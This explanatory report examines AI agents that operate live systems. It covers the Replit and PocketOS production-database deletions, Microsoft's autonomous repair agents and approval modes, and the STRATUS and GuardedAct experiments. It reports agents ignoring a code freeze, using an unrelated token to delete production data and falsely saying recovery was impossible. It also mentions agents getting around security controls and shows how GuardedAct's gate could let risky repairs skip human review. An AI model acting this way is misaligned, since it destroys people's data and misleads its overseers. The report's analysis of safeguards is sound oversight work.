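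In the wiki incident, unlike the one in December, a person made the decision and the AI tool only advised. Many teams now divide the work this way, including the Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro. In an example from Somarouthu, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and within 14 minutes the team's agent had delivered a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended action. The on-call engineer read this and replied with one sentence. Kiro Crew, which Amazon released in August 2026, lets agents investigate incidents without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). An engineer may therefore see only the finished result, and can find out that the advice rests on an outdated wiki page only if the agent cites the page and the engineer checks it.

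## Databases deleted by coding agents: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Coding agents deleted live databases belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies, in July 2025 and PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. Amazon could rebuild the environment that Kiro reportedly deleted, but a company that loses customer records needs a copy that the agent did not also delete. SaaStr and PocketOS both got their data back after first believing that they had lost some or all of it. The companies hosting the databases confirmed the deletions, but several of the best-known details come only from SaaStr and PocketOS.

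### The code freeze on Replit

Replit is an online service where people build programs by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. The agent could reach live records because the app used one database for both development and real use. SaaStr admits it had never thought to check this.

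In a reply quoted by SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". He also offered Lemkin a refund. Fortune (2025) quotes him acknowledging the "code freeze" complaint as well. In these replies, Masad does not give the number of records or warnings, or a reason for the deletion, so those details come only from Lemkin and from what the agent wrote.

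### The agent's wrong answer about recovery

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's rollback feature had already covered databases for two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post by the company that supplied Replit's databases, explains that each checkpoint included the data as well as the code. The Stack found the same information in Replit's quick-start guide, which Lemkin could have checked.

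SaaStr describes the agent's false answer about recovery as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion. It also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error without any intent to deceive. A language model can produce a confident answer about recovery without looking anything up. The word "panicked" is also weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

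A wrong answer like this wastes time in which the deletion could still be reversed. Replit's database supplier typically kept database history for up to seven days, so an owner who believed the agent and stopped trying to recover the data for a week could have lost it permanently.

Agents can also report deletions that never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, posted in May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) wrote that an agent run by the hosting company Railway had reported erasing a production database and suggested looking for a backup. Railway's support bot replied that the change had never taken effect, because the user's screenshots showed it as discarded.

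### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS also kept its database on Railway. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its test environment. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent ran into credentials that did not match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the disk on which Railway stores a service's data.
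2. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, and found an API token, the kind that programs send with their commands, in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion.
4. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The volume held the production database.

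Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives no duration, but it confirms the token and the request, and that such requests took effect immediately and could not be undone. Nobody could realistically have stepped in once the agent had sent the request.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane argues that every Railway token gave full control and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the easiest option gave too much access. Even a token limited to one project or environment might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production, where it could probably still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed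 a token limited to one kind of operation.

Accounts of the damage also changed over time. On Saturday, Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, that the newest copy he could restore was three months old, and that after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover more. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

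Railway restored the data on Sunday, so PocketOS was missing three months of data for about two days. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the work took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed the recovery.

It is less clear why a 30-minute job took two days to begin. Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper but complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had acted as soon as he found out. Part of the reason may be that some Railway employees did not know what could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Yet that spring an employee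 had told another customer, grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes (*Data recovery request for project talented-blessing (dab15672-ba39-4628-9ee4-9b3258156be3)*).

### Getting deleted data back

Rolling back the code would not have helped PocketOS, because the bookings were stored in the database. On Replit, returning to a checkpoint now restores the code and the development database but never changes production data.

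**Snapshots** are copies of a disk at one moment. Railway can take them daily, weekly or monthly, and they work well when a bad change damages records on a volume that still exists. But according to Railway's *Backups*, wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A customer, tlonny, raised this danger in 2025 in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

**Point-in-time recovery** combines a full copy of a database with a continuous log of every later change. To restore the data, the system loads the last full copy made before the chosen moment and replays the log up to that moment. This suits a case like Lemkin's, where the owner wants the data as it was just before a destructive command. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a version that keeps the log in separate storage. For Postgres, a widely used database program, it keeps the log for about four weeks. The owner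 has to switch it on beforehand, since it cannot restore the database to a moment before its first full copy.

Restoring a database can also destroy data. Replit's point-in-time restore replaces the live data, so anything customers entered after the chosen moment is lost, and the owner cannot return to the later version. Railway instead restores to a separate database and leaves the live one in place, so the owner can copy over just the missing records.

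With **delayed deletion**, the provider hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its website, and after the PocketOS incident it extended the delay to deletions requested through its API. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon. The delay would probably not have helped Lemkin, because Masad's wording suggests that the agent deleted data inside the database but not the database itself.

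The last method is to keep **backups under separate credentials**, so that whoever can delete the data cannot also delete the copy. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* shows how to export the database every night to a separate storage area, either on Railway or with another company. A token with access to the whole Railway account could presumably erase a copy on Railway, even though it is stored separately, but not a copy with another company. Railway's disaster backups saved PocketOS because the agent's request did not reach them.

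| Method | SaaStr on Replit | PocketOS on Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Code rollback alone | No help | No help |
| Snapshots on the same volume | Would have helped | No help; the deletion took them too |
| Point-in-time recovery | Would have helped most | Probably, if the agent had left the log alone |
| Delayed deletion of a volume | Probably no help | Would have helped most |
| Backup under separate credentials | Would have helped, minus recent changes | Would have helped, minus recent changes |

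The older the backup copy, the more recent changes are lost. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other people's code, deleted part of its production data by mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), GitLab could not recover changes made between 17:20 and midnight, including about 700 new user accounts. That is about 105 new accounts an hour. At that rate, an hourly backup would have limited the loss to about 105 accounts at most, while a daily one could have lost up to about 2,520.

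GitLab was lucky to lose so little. InfoQ (2017) reports that GitLab's regular backups were not working, that the ones in cloud storage were empty, and that the copy it used existed only because an engineer happened to make it six hours earlier. Railway's guide therefore recommends practicing a restore and recording how old the copy was and how long the restore took. The copy PocketOS had on Saturday was three months old.

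### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin told his agent to change nothing, and Crane's project had written safety rules. Both protections were instructions, which a model may fail to follow. With an enforced limit, the system that receives a prohibited command rejects it, whatever the model has read or concluded.

Whoever writes an agent's instructions also has to anticipate the danger. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted in its "confession" forbade destructive *git* commands (git is the most common version-control program). The agent wrote that it had broken this rule, and most people would read the rule broadly enough to agree, but its wording did not cover deleting a volume on Railway, which is not a git command. If the token had worked only for domains, no such rule would have been needed, because Railway would have refused every other request.

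Replit moved from the first kind of protection to the second. Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's agent can no longer modify the production database that Replit manages, and it reads live data from a read-only copy. If Lemkin's agent sent the same command today, it would damage test data instead of live data, even if it ignored every warning.

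The agent can still affect the production database in one way, by deleting a table or column in the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit makes the same structural change to the live database. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so protection at that point depends on a person reading the warning.

Railway's 48-hour delay applied to deletions made by clicking a button on its website, but not to requests sent to the API, which PocketOS's agent used. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for AI tools with a fixed set of actions, and writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That may be true of the connection, but an agent that finds a powerful token in a file does not have to use that connection. Delaying API requests is the better protection because the delay applies to anyone who holds a token.

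Cursor also advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but nobody has publicly explained why they did not stop this one. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### People delete databases too

People often reply to these stories that human operators have always made the same mistake. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted production data with the same `volumeDelete` request. The customer had two conflicting volumes, tried to fix the conflict by deleting one, and picked the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the public thread ends with no recovery reported. Railway changed the API only after Crane's post, which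 millions of people saw.

GitLab's engineer similarly ran a deletion on the wrong server. He was watching the command, noticed the mistake after a second or two and stopped it, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained (GitLab, 2017).

These cases show that the `volumeDelete` request was dangerous whoever sent it, and that delays and separate backups protect against deletions by both people and agents. But concluding that agents are no riskier than people would require comparing deletions per thousand changes by people and by agents with similar access, and none of the companies has published those figures.

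The two people also made a different kind of mistake from Crane's agent. They picked the wrong target, while the agent used a token meant for another job to carry out a deletion that nobody had requested. Abdelwahab adds, without offering data, that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The GitLab engineer did stop, which saved 1.5% of the data.

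## Microsoft's agents that repair cloud systems

Microsoft wants agents to change live systems, whereas SaaStr and PocketOS did not want an agent to change their live data. Microsoft's engineers could therefore decide in advance what the agents may do and what happens when a repair fails. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), Malik, who works on networking for Microsoft's cloud, Azure, describes a closed loop that repairs routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in a network with millions of customers. Malik argues for it mainly because a network fault can spread within seconds, while engineers take minutes or hours to investigate and fix it.

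### One fault, four agents

Malik lists the duties of the system's four agents but doesn't follow a real incident through it. Suppose a router starts dropping traffic because one of its settings has drifted from the intended value.

The intake agent classifies the fault and judges how urgent it is. It looks up what the router connects to and what has gone wrong there before, then decides whether the system can handle this kind of incident without a person.

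The planning agent looks for the most likely cause and picks a repair from a library of playbooks, which are procedures with set conditions, steps and checks. The system builds these playbooks by recording how engineers resolve incidents, and tests them against past incidents before using them. The engineers' judgement therefore still shapes the repair, but they made those judgements about earlier faults. The plan includes criteria for success and for aborting the repair. Because language models can be inconsistent, conventional software checks every plan against fixed rules, and critical decisions need several separate model runs to agree.

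Before a repair, the system estimates the blast radius, or how much damage the repair could do if it went wrong. It checks which services and customers would suffer, whether other equipment could carry the router's traffic, and whether other work in progress could add to the damage. For example, restarting the router may be harmless on most nights but cut customers off if its backup is already down for maintenance. If the estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the system blocks the repair and passes the incident to a person. There are also limits on how often agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once.

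The execution agent then locks the router, saves a snapshot of its settings, and applies the repair one step at a time, checking the result as it goes. Finally, the verification agent tests the router, compares its state with the plan, and monitors it for a set period. If the router's health gets worse, the system restores the snapshot without asking anyone. It calls a person if any agent stops responding.

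Malik requires every action to be reversible but also lists "destructive" as a risk level, without explaining how a destructive action can be reversible. Restoring a snapshot brings back the old settings, but not the traffic that customers lost in the meantime. For those customers, the blast-radius check matters more than the rollback because it happens before the change.

### How an agent gains and loses autonomy

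Agents in this system earn their autonomy in stages:

| Level | Malik's name for it | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | Suggests a repair | Carries it out |
| 1 | Supervised | Carries out approved repairs | Approves each one beforehand |
| 2 | Monitored | Acts alone | Reviews the repair afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | Acts alone on approved kinds of incident | Nothing |
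| 4 | Self-improving | Also revises its own procedures | Not specified |

The names "supervised" and "monitored" are misleading, because in both cases nobody needs to watch the agent while it works. "Supervised" means approval beforehand, and "monitored" means review afterward.

Promotion depends on five measures: how often the agent resolves incidents correctly, how long it takes, how often its actions are unnecessary or wrong, how often the system rolls them back, and how often people override it. All five have to meet thresholds for a minimum period, but Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the length of the period.

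If too many repairs fail for one kind of incident, the agent automatically drops to a lower level for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds of incidents, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. Frequent human overrides trigger a review. Knight Capital had no such rules for its order router.

Automatic demotion happens only after repairs fail, so it doesn't prevent the first few failures. If the limit were a 10% failure rate over the last 50 incidents, for example, five repairs would have to fail before the agent lost any authority.

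The measures also become less informative at level 3. People can't override decisions they never see, so a low override rate is no longer evidence that the agent is right. The success rate depends largely on the verification agent, which may pass a repair that only treats a symptom. If the router's setting drifted again a week later and the agent corrected it again, the system might count two successes. To compensate, engineers could review a random sample of these repairs, using the system's log of every decision and its written explanation of each repair.

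### What Malik's results leave out

According to Malik, the system on its own resolves over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, and has cut the time to resolve the incidents it handles alone from hours to minutes. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those caused harm visible to customers. The system rolled back a "small percentage" of repairs, all within the time allowed, and no repair affected more than the blast-radius check had predicted.

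These are good results, but Malik gives no incident counts, and the 90% figure covers only well-understood faults. If those faults made up 40% of all incidents, fixing 90% of them would resolve about 36% of the total. For all the kinds of incident the system supports, Malik says only that it resolves "the majority", and people still handle many other kinds.

The missing counts also make the safety record hard to judge. By a common rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. If the system made 100 unnecessary repairs without visible harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. After 10,000 such repairs, the limit would be about 0.03%.

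Malik also reports "zero critical incidents", but defines this to mean that no potentially harmful action reached production "without appropriate verification". A harmful action that passed verification would therefore not count. All the figures come from Malik's own paper, which cites no outside measurement. Malik acknowledges that technical safeguards don't fully settle who is accountable and recommends that companies assign clear ownership of agents' decisions. The paper doesn't say who had that ownership in this deployment.

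### Azure SRE Agent and its approval button

Microsoft also sells its cloud customers a repair agent called Azure SRE Agent, named after the site reliability engineers who keep online services running. Microsoft lets it run any command in Azure's command-line tool that the customer's permissions allow. The main exceptions are commands that delete anything and commands that act on Key Vault, where customers store passwords and encryption keys. Customers can also lock particular resources against changes. Similar enforced limits would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The agent can still do damage, because the permitted commands include resizing machines and giving other accounts access.

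Microsoft illustrates the product with an example in which an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. A program's memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%. The agent finds no recent deployments, finds that a restart fixed a similar problem in January, and proposes another restart. Someone presses "Approve", memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

The restart was probably a temporary fix, because memory use that climbs for hours and falls after a restart suggests a leak. If memory use started climbing again from 42% at 1:30, it would be back at 94% shortly after 6 a.m. The agent checked its repair too soon to notice this. Microsoft says the agent does this while the customer sleeps, but in the mode Microsoft describes, someone has to be awake to approve the repair.

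That mode is called *review*, as opposed to *autonomous*, and only agent administrators can approve actions in it. According to Microsoft, the approval button covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a program. Unless the customer sets up separate controls, the agent can still query outside data sources, post in Teams and send emails without approval, even though an email that wrongly tells customers an outage is over can't be rolled back.

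In the 3:47 example, the agent also acknowledges the alert before anyone approves the repair. A paging system normally stops calling other engineers once an alert is acknowledged, because acknowledgment means that someone has taken charge. If the on-call engineer then sleeps through the request for approval, the fault could go unattended.

### Conflicting advice on serious incidents

Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the kinds of incident where people consistently approve them. A new agent starts in review mode. But customers also write response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of incident, and new plans default to autonomous mode.

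Microsoft's *Incident response plans* advises customers to start new plans in review mode too. But the same page recommends autonomous mode for "P1 outages", the most serious kind, and review mode for less serious alerts.

Microsoft's *Incident platforms* explains that connecting the agent to an alerting service can create a "quickstart" plan that handles the most serious alerts in fully autonomous mode, so some customers may have an autonomous plan they didn't write. The quickstart plan runs alongside the customer's own plans, and two plans may process the same incident. A customer's own plan may be in review mode, but the quickstart plan could still act first if the agent has permission to make the change. Microsoft tells customers who write their own plans to delete the quickstart one.

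There are reasons for both recommendations, because waiting for approval and making a wrong repair both do the most harm during a serious outage. Severity therefore seems a poor basis for choosing a mode. A better basis would be whether the team has seen the fault before and how easily it could reverse the repair. A trial of two to four weeks also provides little evidence about serious outages, because a team that has one every two months will probably see none in that time.

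Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of posts about the product, includes a guide for web servers that recommends starting with recurring and less serious incidents and moving to more serious ones once the team trusts the results. The guide covers an agent that can only read data and recommend fixes, the setup it says customers typically start with.

Another Microsoft post, from August 2026, argues against relying on approval for everything, because people who must approve every meaningful action are still operating the system one click at a time. The post assumes that an agent will eventually do something wrong, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in a log that it reads. It recommends keeping human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences and making many more of the other actions safe enough to run without review. The next section covers experiments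 that try to calculate which actions are safe enough.

### Microsoft's figure of 35,000 incidents

Microsoft uses Azure SRE Agent on its own services, but its accounts of the results differ. In March, Jain (2026) wrote in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* that the agent had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and was saving over 20,000 engineering hours "every month". Microsoft later removed "every month" from the post. In April, AbdulAziz (2026) gave the same number of incidents in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, but described them as "handled autonomously" over nine months, with more than 50,000 hours saved.

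If all the savings came from those 35,000 incidents, the three versions imply very different savings for each one:

| Hours saved, as Microsoft words it | Saving per incident |
|---|---|
| 20,000 in total | 34 minutes |
| 50,000 in nine months | 86 minutes |
| 20,000 every month, over nine months | More than 5 hours |

The change from "mitigated" to "handled autonomously" matters more for oversight. An agent can mitigate an incident with a repair that a person approved, and it can handle one by investigating it and leaving the repair to someone else. AbdulAziz's own post describes the agent as resolving "some issues autonomously" and stresses human approval. The product's dashboard separately counts incidents that the agent resolved alone, those where it helped a person, and those that a person resolved using its findings. Neither post gives this breakdown for Microsoft's 35,000 incidents.

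Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, and had resolved "up to 50%" of them without human intervention. Half of 1.5 million is 750,000, more than 20 times April's figure, but "up to" gives only a maximum, so the average is unclear. Wider use probably explains some of the increase, but Microsoft may also be counting more kinds of event as incidents.

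AbdulAziz's most striking figure comes from the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts websites and other programs. The team's average time to mitigate incidents fell from 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes with the agent. AbdulAziz doesn't say how many incidents this covers or whether the incidents behind the two averages were equally difficult, and a few that stayed open for weeks could have raised the earlier average a lot. None of these posts includes the number of agent repairs that failed or made an incident worse.

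### Who should respond first?

Boris Tane, a software engineer, thinks agents should be the first to respond to every incident, and he is building a company around the idea. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that engineers designed alarms and on-call rotas around how disruptive it is to interrupt a person. They set thresholds high to avoid waking anyone needlessly, so small problems can grow unnoticed. An agent could run thousands of checks and investigate anything odd. It would dismiss false alarms, fix what it could, and page an engineer only for a novel problem, with the evidence already assembled.

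Tane's proposal mostly removes people from triage and diagnosis. He would allow some automated fixes, but he wants an investigation to end with a pull request that an engineer accepts or rejects.

The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein replied a day later on the blog Surfing Complexity. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents but doubts that they will always call for help in time. An agent may instead attempt a repair, make the incident worse, and try again. The people who eventually step in would face a problem that was too hard for the agent, in a system the agent has changed. They might also have to counter changes the agent is still making.

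Hochstein sees this as a cost of using agents for such a wide range of faults. Software that can respond to many situations has to be complex, which makes its failures harder to understand. Agents can also pursue a goal in ways that no colleague would. Hochstein cites two security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls.

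Tane's plan therefore depends on an agent recognizing when it can't solve a problem. Malik's system tries to do this by estimating its confidence and flagging incidents that look statistically unusual, but Malik doesn't report how often the system misses problems it can't solve.

Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's model Claude running, has seen Claude find a problem that a person would have missed and repeatedly misdiagnose a familiar one. On New Year's Eve 2025, Palcuie asked Claude to investigate a rise in server errors. Claude traced them to a bug in image processing, then found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. These accounts were among roughly 4,000 that someone had created at about the same time, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug without calling the team that handles account abuse.

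Claude's servers store intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for each new word. When they lose the cache, they have to redo that work, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude misread this as a surge in demand each time and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Claude can learn this one pattern from written instructions, but Palcuie expects it to make the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

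An agent that made this mistake while acting alone would probably not have paged anyone, because it would have had high confidence in its answer. It might have added servers and reduced the errors without fixing the cache. Malik's rule that several model runs must agree might not have helped either, since Claude gave the same wrong answer every time.

When Palcuie gave this talk in March 2026, Claude could not fix Anthropic's incidents. Models have improved since then, and Anthropic now uses Claude as the first responder for failures in the internal systems that test and deliver its code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes still go to the on-call engineer as pull requests, but one engineer has built an agent that gradually turns new features on or off by itself, using that engineer's permissions.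 A feature switch is usually easy to reverse, but the Kiro case showed that borrowed permissions are dangerous when they are wider than anyone expected.

Others would keep agents from changing anything during an incident. Salter (2026) interviewed Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs for *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*. Long favors read-only access. She argues that any access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that responders have enough to do without having to "unwind a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

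Tane's plan could also leave engineers out of practice, because they would mostly see novel incidents. Kalache (2026) points out in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers learn how their systems fail by working on routine incidents, where mistakes are relatively safe. Palcuie doubts that engineers learn much by approving a rollback that Claude suggested.

Companies could reduce the danger Hochstein describes by limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt in one incident. After two failed attempts, for example, the agent could lose its permission to change anything until a person restored it. The engineer who took over would then have at most two of the agent's changes to sort out, and the agent could not make more in the meantime. Azure SRE Agent already limits how often it repeats an investigation before it calls a person, but an agent that may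 also make repairs can do a lot of damage in a single investigation.

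## Experiments that let an agent act alone only when it can undo the action

If an agent can reliably reverse its own repairs, a company may not need a person to approve each one. Several research groups have built agents on this idea and tested them by deliberately causing faults in small online services. Some agents try a repair and undo it if it makes things worse. Others estimate beforehand how far a repair's effects could spread and how easily someone could reverse it, and send the riskier repairs to a person.

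### STRATUS: repair, measure, undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs programs running under Kubernetes without human intervention. Its detection and diagnosis agents can only read data. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them if they fail.

The system needs a way to tell whether a repair has helped, so it calculates a severity score:

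**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before each attempt, the mitigation agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state and the mitigation agent can try a different plan, up to nine times.

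Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*. In one of their examples, the severity score starts at 15. The agent stops every copy of a program, raising the score to 24. It then installs a faulty version and starts three copies, raising the score to 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent puts everything back and the score returns to 15. Because every attempt ends at or below its starting score, severity between attempts can never exceed its original level.

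The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, so customers in this example would experience the states that scored 24 and 30. The guarantee also covers only what the score counts. If a repair deleted customer records without triggering an alert, the score would not change and the system would keep the repair.

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- **Only one agent makes changes at a time.** A lock enforces this among STRATUS's own agents. In a real company, engineers and pipelines may be changing the same system during an incident, and the lock doesn't bind them.
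- **Undo restores the earlier state exactly.** STRATUS keeps a list of its changes and reverses them starting with the latest. It rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for an application's own data and for effects outside the system.
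- **Each attempt is short.** The limit of 20 commands keeps an attempt from growing too complex to reverse.

### How much undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two collections, 13 from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. They also ran versions that could not retry, or could retry but not undo. These are the shares of problems that each version solved with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

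| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, undoing a failed attempt and retrying from a clean state solved seven more problems than a single attempt, while retrying from wherever the last attempt had ended solved only one more. Failed repairs apparently left the system harder to fix, which is what Hochstein fears will happen when agents respond to real incidents.

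On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate, because the repairs were so easy that there was little damage to undo. In eight of the 18 problems, the fault disappeared once STRATUS restarted the affected program, because the software causing the fault no longer recognized the program. A real misconfiguration would usually survive a restart.

Retrying also takes time. STRATUS spent an average of 13.5 minutes on each AIOpsLab problem, compared with less than four minutes for the best competing agent. It retried at least five times on over 30% of the problems. During a real outage, customers would have to wait through the retries. Current models would probably need fewer of them, but some commands would still be irreversible.

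### GuardedAct: scoring a repair before it runs

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system designed to catch harmful repairs before they affect customers. In it, a language model can propose five kinds of repair: restarting a service, draining it (sending it no new requests), shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, or restoring an earlier configuration.

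GuardedAct first tries each proposal in a *sandbox*, a simplified copy of the system that replays five minutes of recent measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds. It then calculates the blast radius, B:

**B = sum of w(s) × p(s) over the services within three steps of the target**

GuardedAct finds these services on a map of service dependencies. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The other factor, p(s), is the fraction of the simulated minute during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded when its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

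Suppose restarting the web shop's checkout would degrade the checkout (weight 0.6) for half of the minute and the payment service (weight 0.4) for a quarter of the minute. The blast radius is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40.

GuardedAct combines this number with a reversibility score, r, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the kind of repair. Cai and colleagues set these scores using 30 past recoveries that people had labeled. The result is the *rollback confidence*:

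**RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)**

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. If RC is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the repair. Otherwise it asks a person.

A restart has a reversibility score of 0.10. If its blast radius is half the maximum, RC = 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55, and GuardedAct sends the restart to a person. A configuration rollback has a score of 0.90. Even if it has the largest blast radius of all the proposals, RC = 1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.90, and GuardedAct carries it out.

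### How a worse proposal can get a restart approved

Because Bmax comes from the same incident, GuardedAct judges each repair against the alternatives that the model happened to suggest. Rearranging the formula gives the largest blast radius at which each kind of repair can still run without a person:

| Repair | r | Runs alone if B is at most | RC if it is the only proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size | 0.90 |
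| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax | 0.45 |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax | 0.30 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax | 0.20 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax | 0.10 |

A configuration rollback always passes the reversibility check, no matter how many services it would disrupt. It may restore a setting that controls every machine at once, or one that no longer suits the programs that now use it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 survey, classifies broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits as high-risk.

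If a restart is the only proposal, it never passes when the sandbox predicts any disruption. Its blast radius is then the maximum, so RC is 0.10 whether the restart would slow one minor service for a few seconds or take down the whole shop.

A restart can also avoid human review if the model proposes another action with a larger blast radius. A restart with a blast radius of 2 goes to a person if it is the only proposal. If the model adds a second proposal with a blast radius of 5, the restart's RC rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.64 and GuardedAct carries it out, although the restart is no safer.

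A fixed Bmax, perhaps taken from past incidents, would solve the last two problems. Cai and colleagues already use 50 past incidents to label each blast radius as low, medium or high, but the formula for RC doesn't include that label. To stop very wide configuration rollbacks, GuardedAct would also need an absolute limit on the blast radius, like the one in Malik's system at Microsoft.

### Less harm, more work for people

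Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network running in 30 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. They caused five kinds of fault: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a bad rate limit and an unstable network connection. They ran 100 trials of each, or 500 in total, and compared four ways of responding:

| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Five kinds of repair, no sandbox | GuardedAct |
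|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

GuardedAct cut the harm to healthy services by about 80% compared with letting the model act directly. More than half of that reduction, 11.4 of 20.4 percentage points, came just from limiting the model to five kinds of repair, and this limit required no human work. The sandbox and the gate accounted for the other nine points, and they sent about a third of all actions to people.

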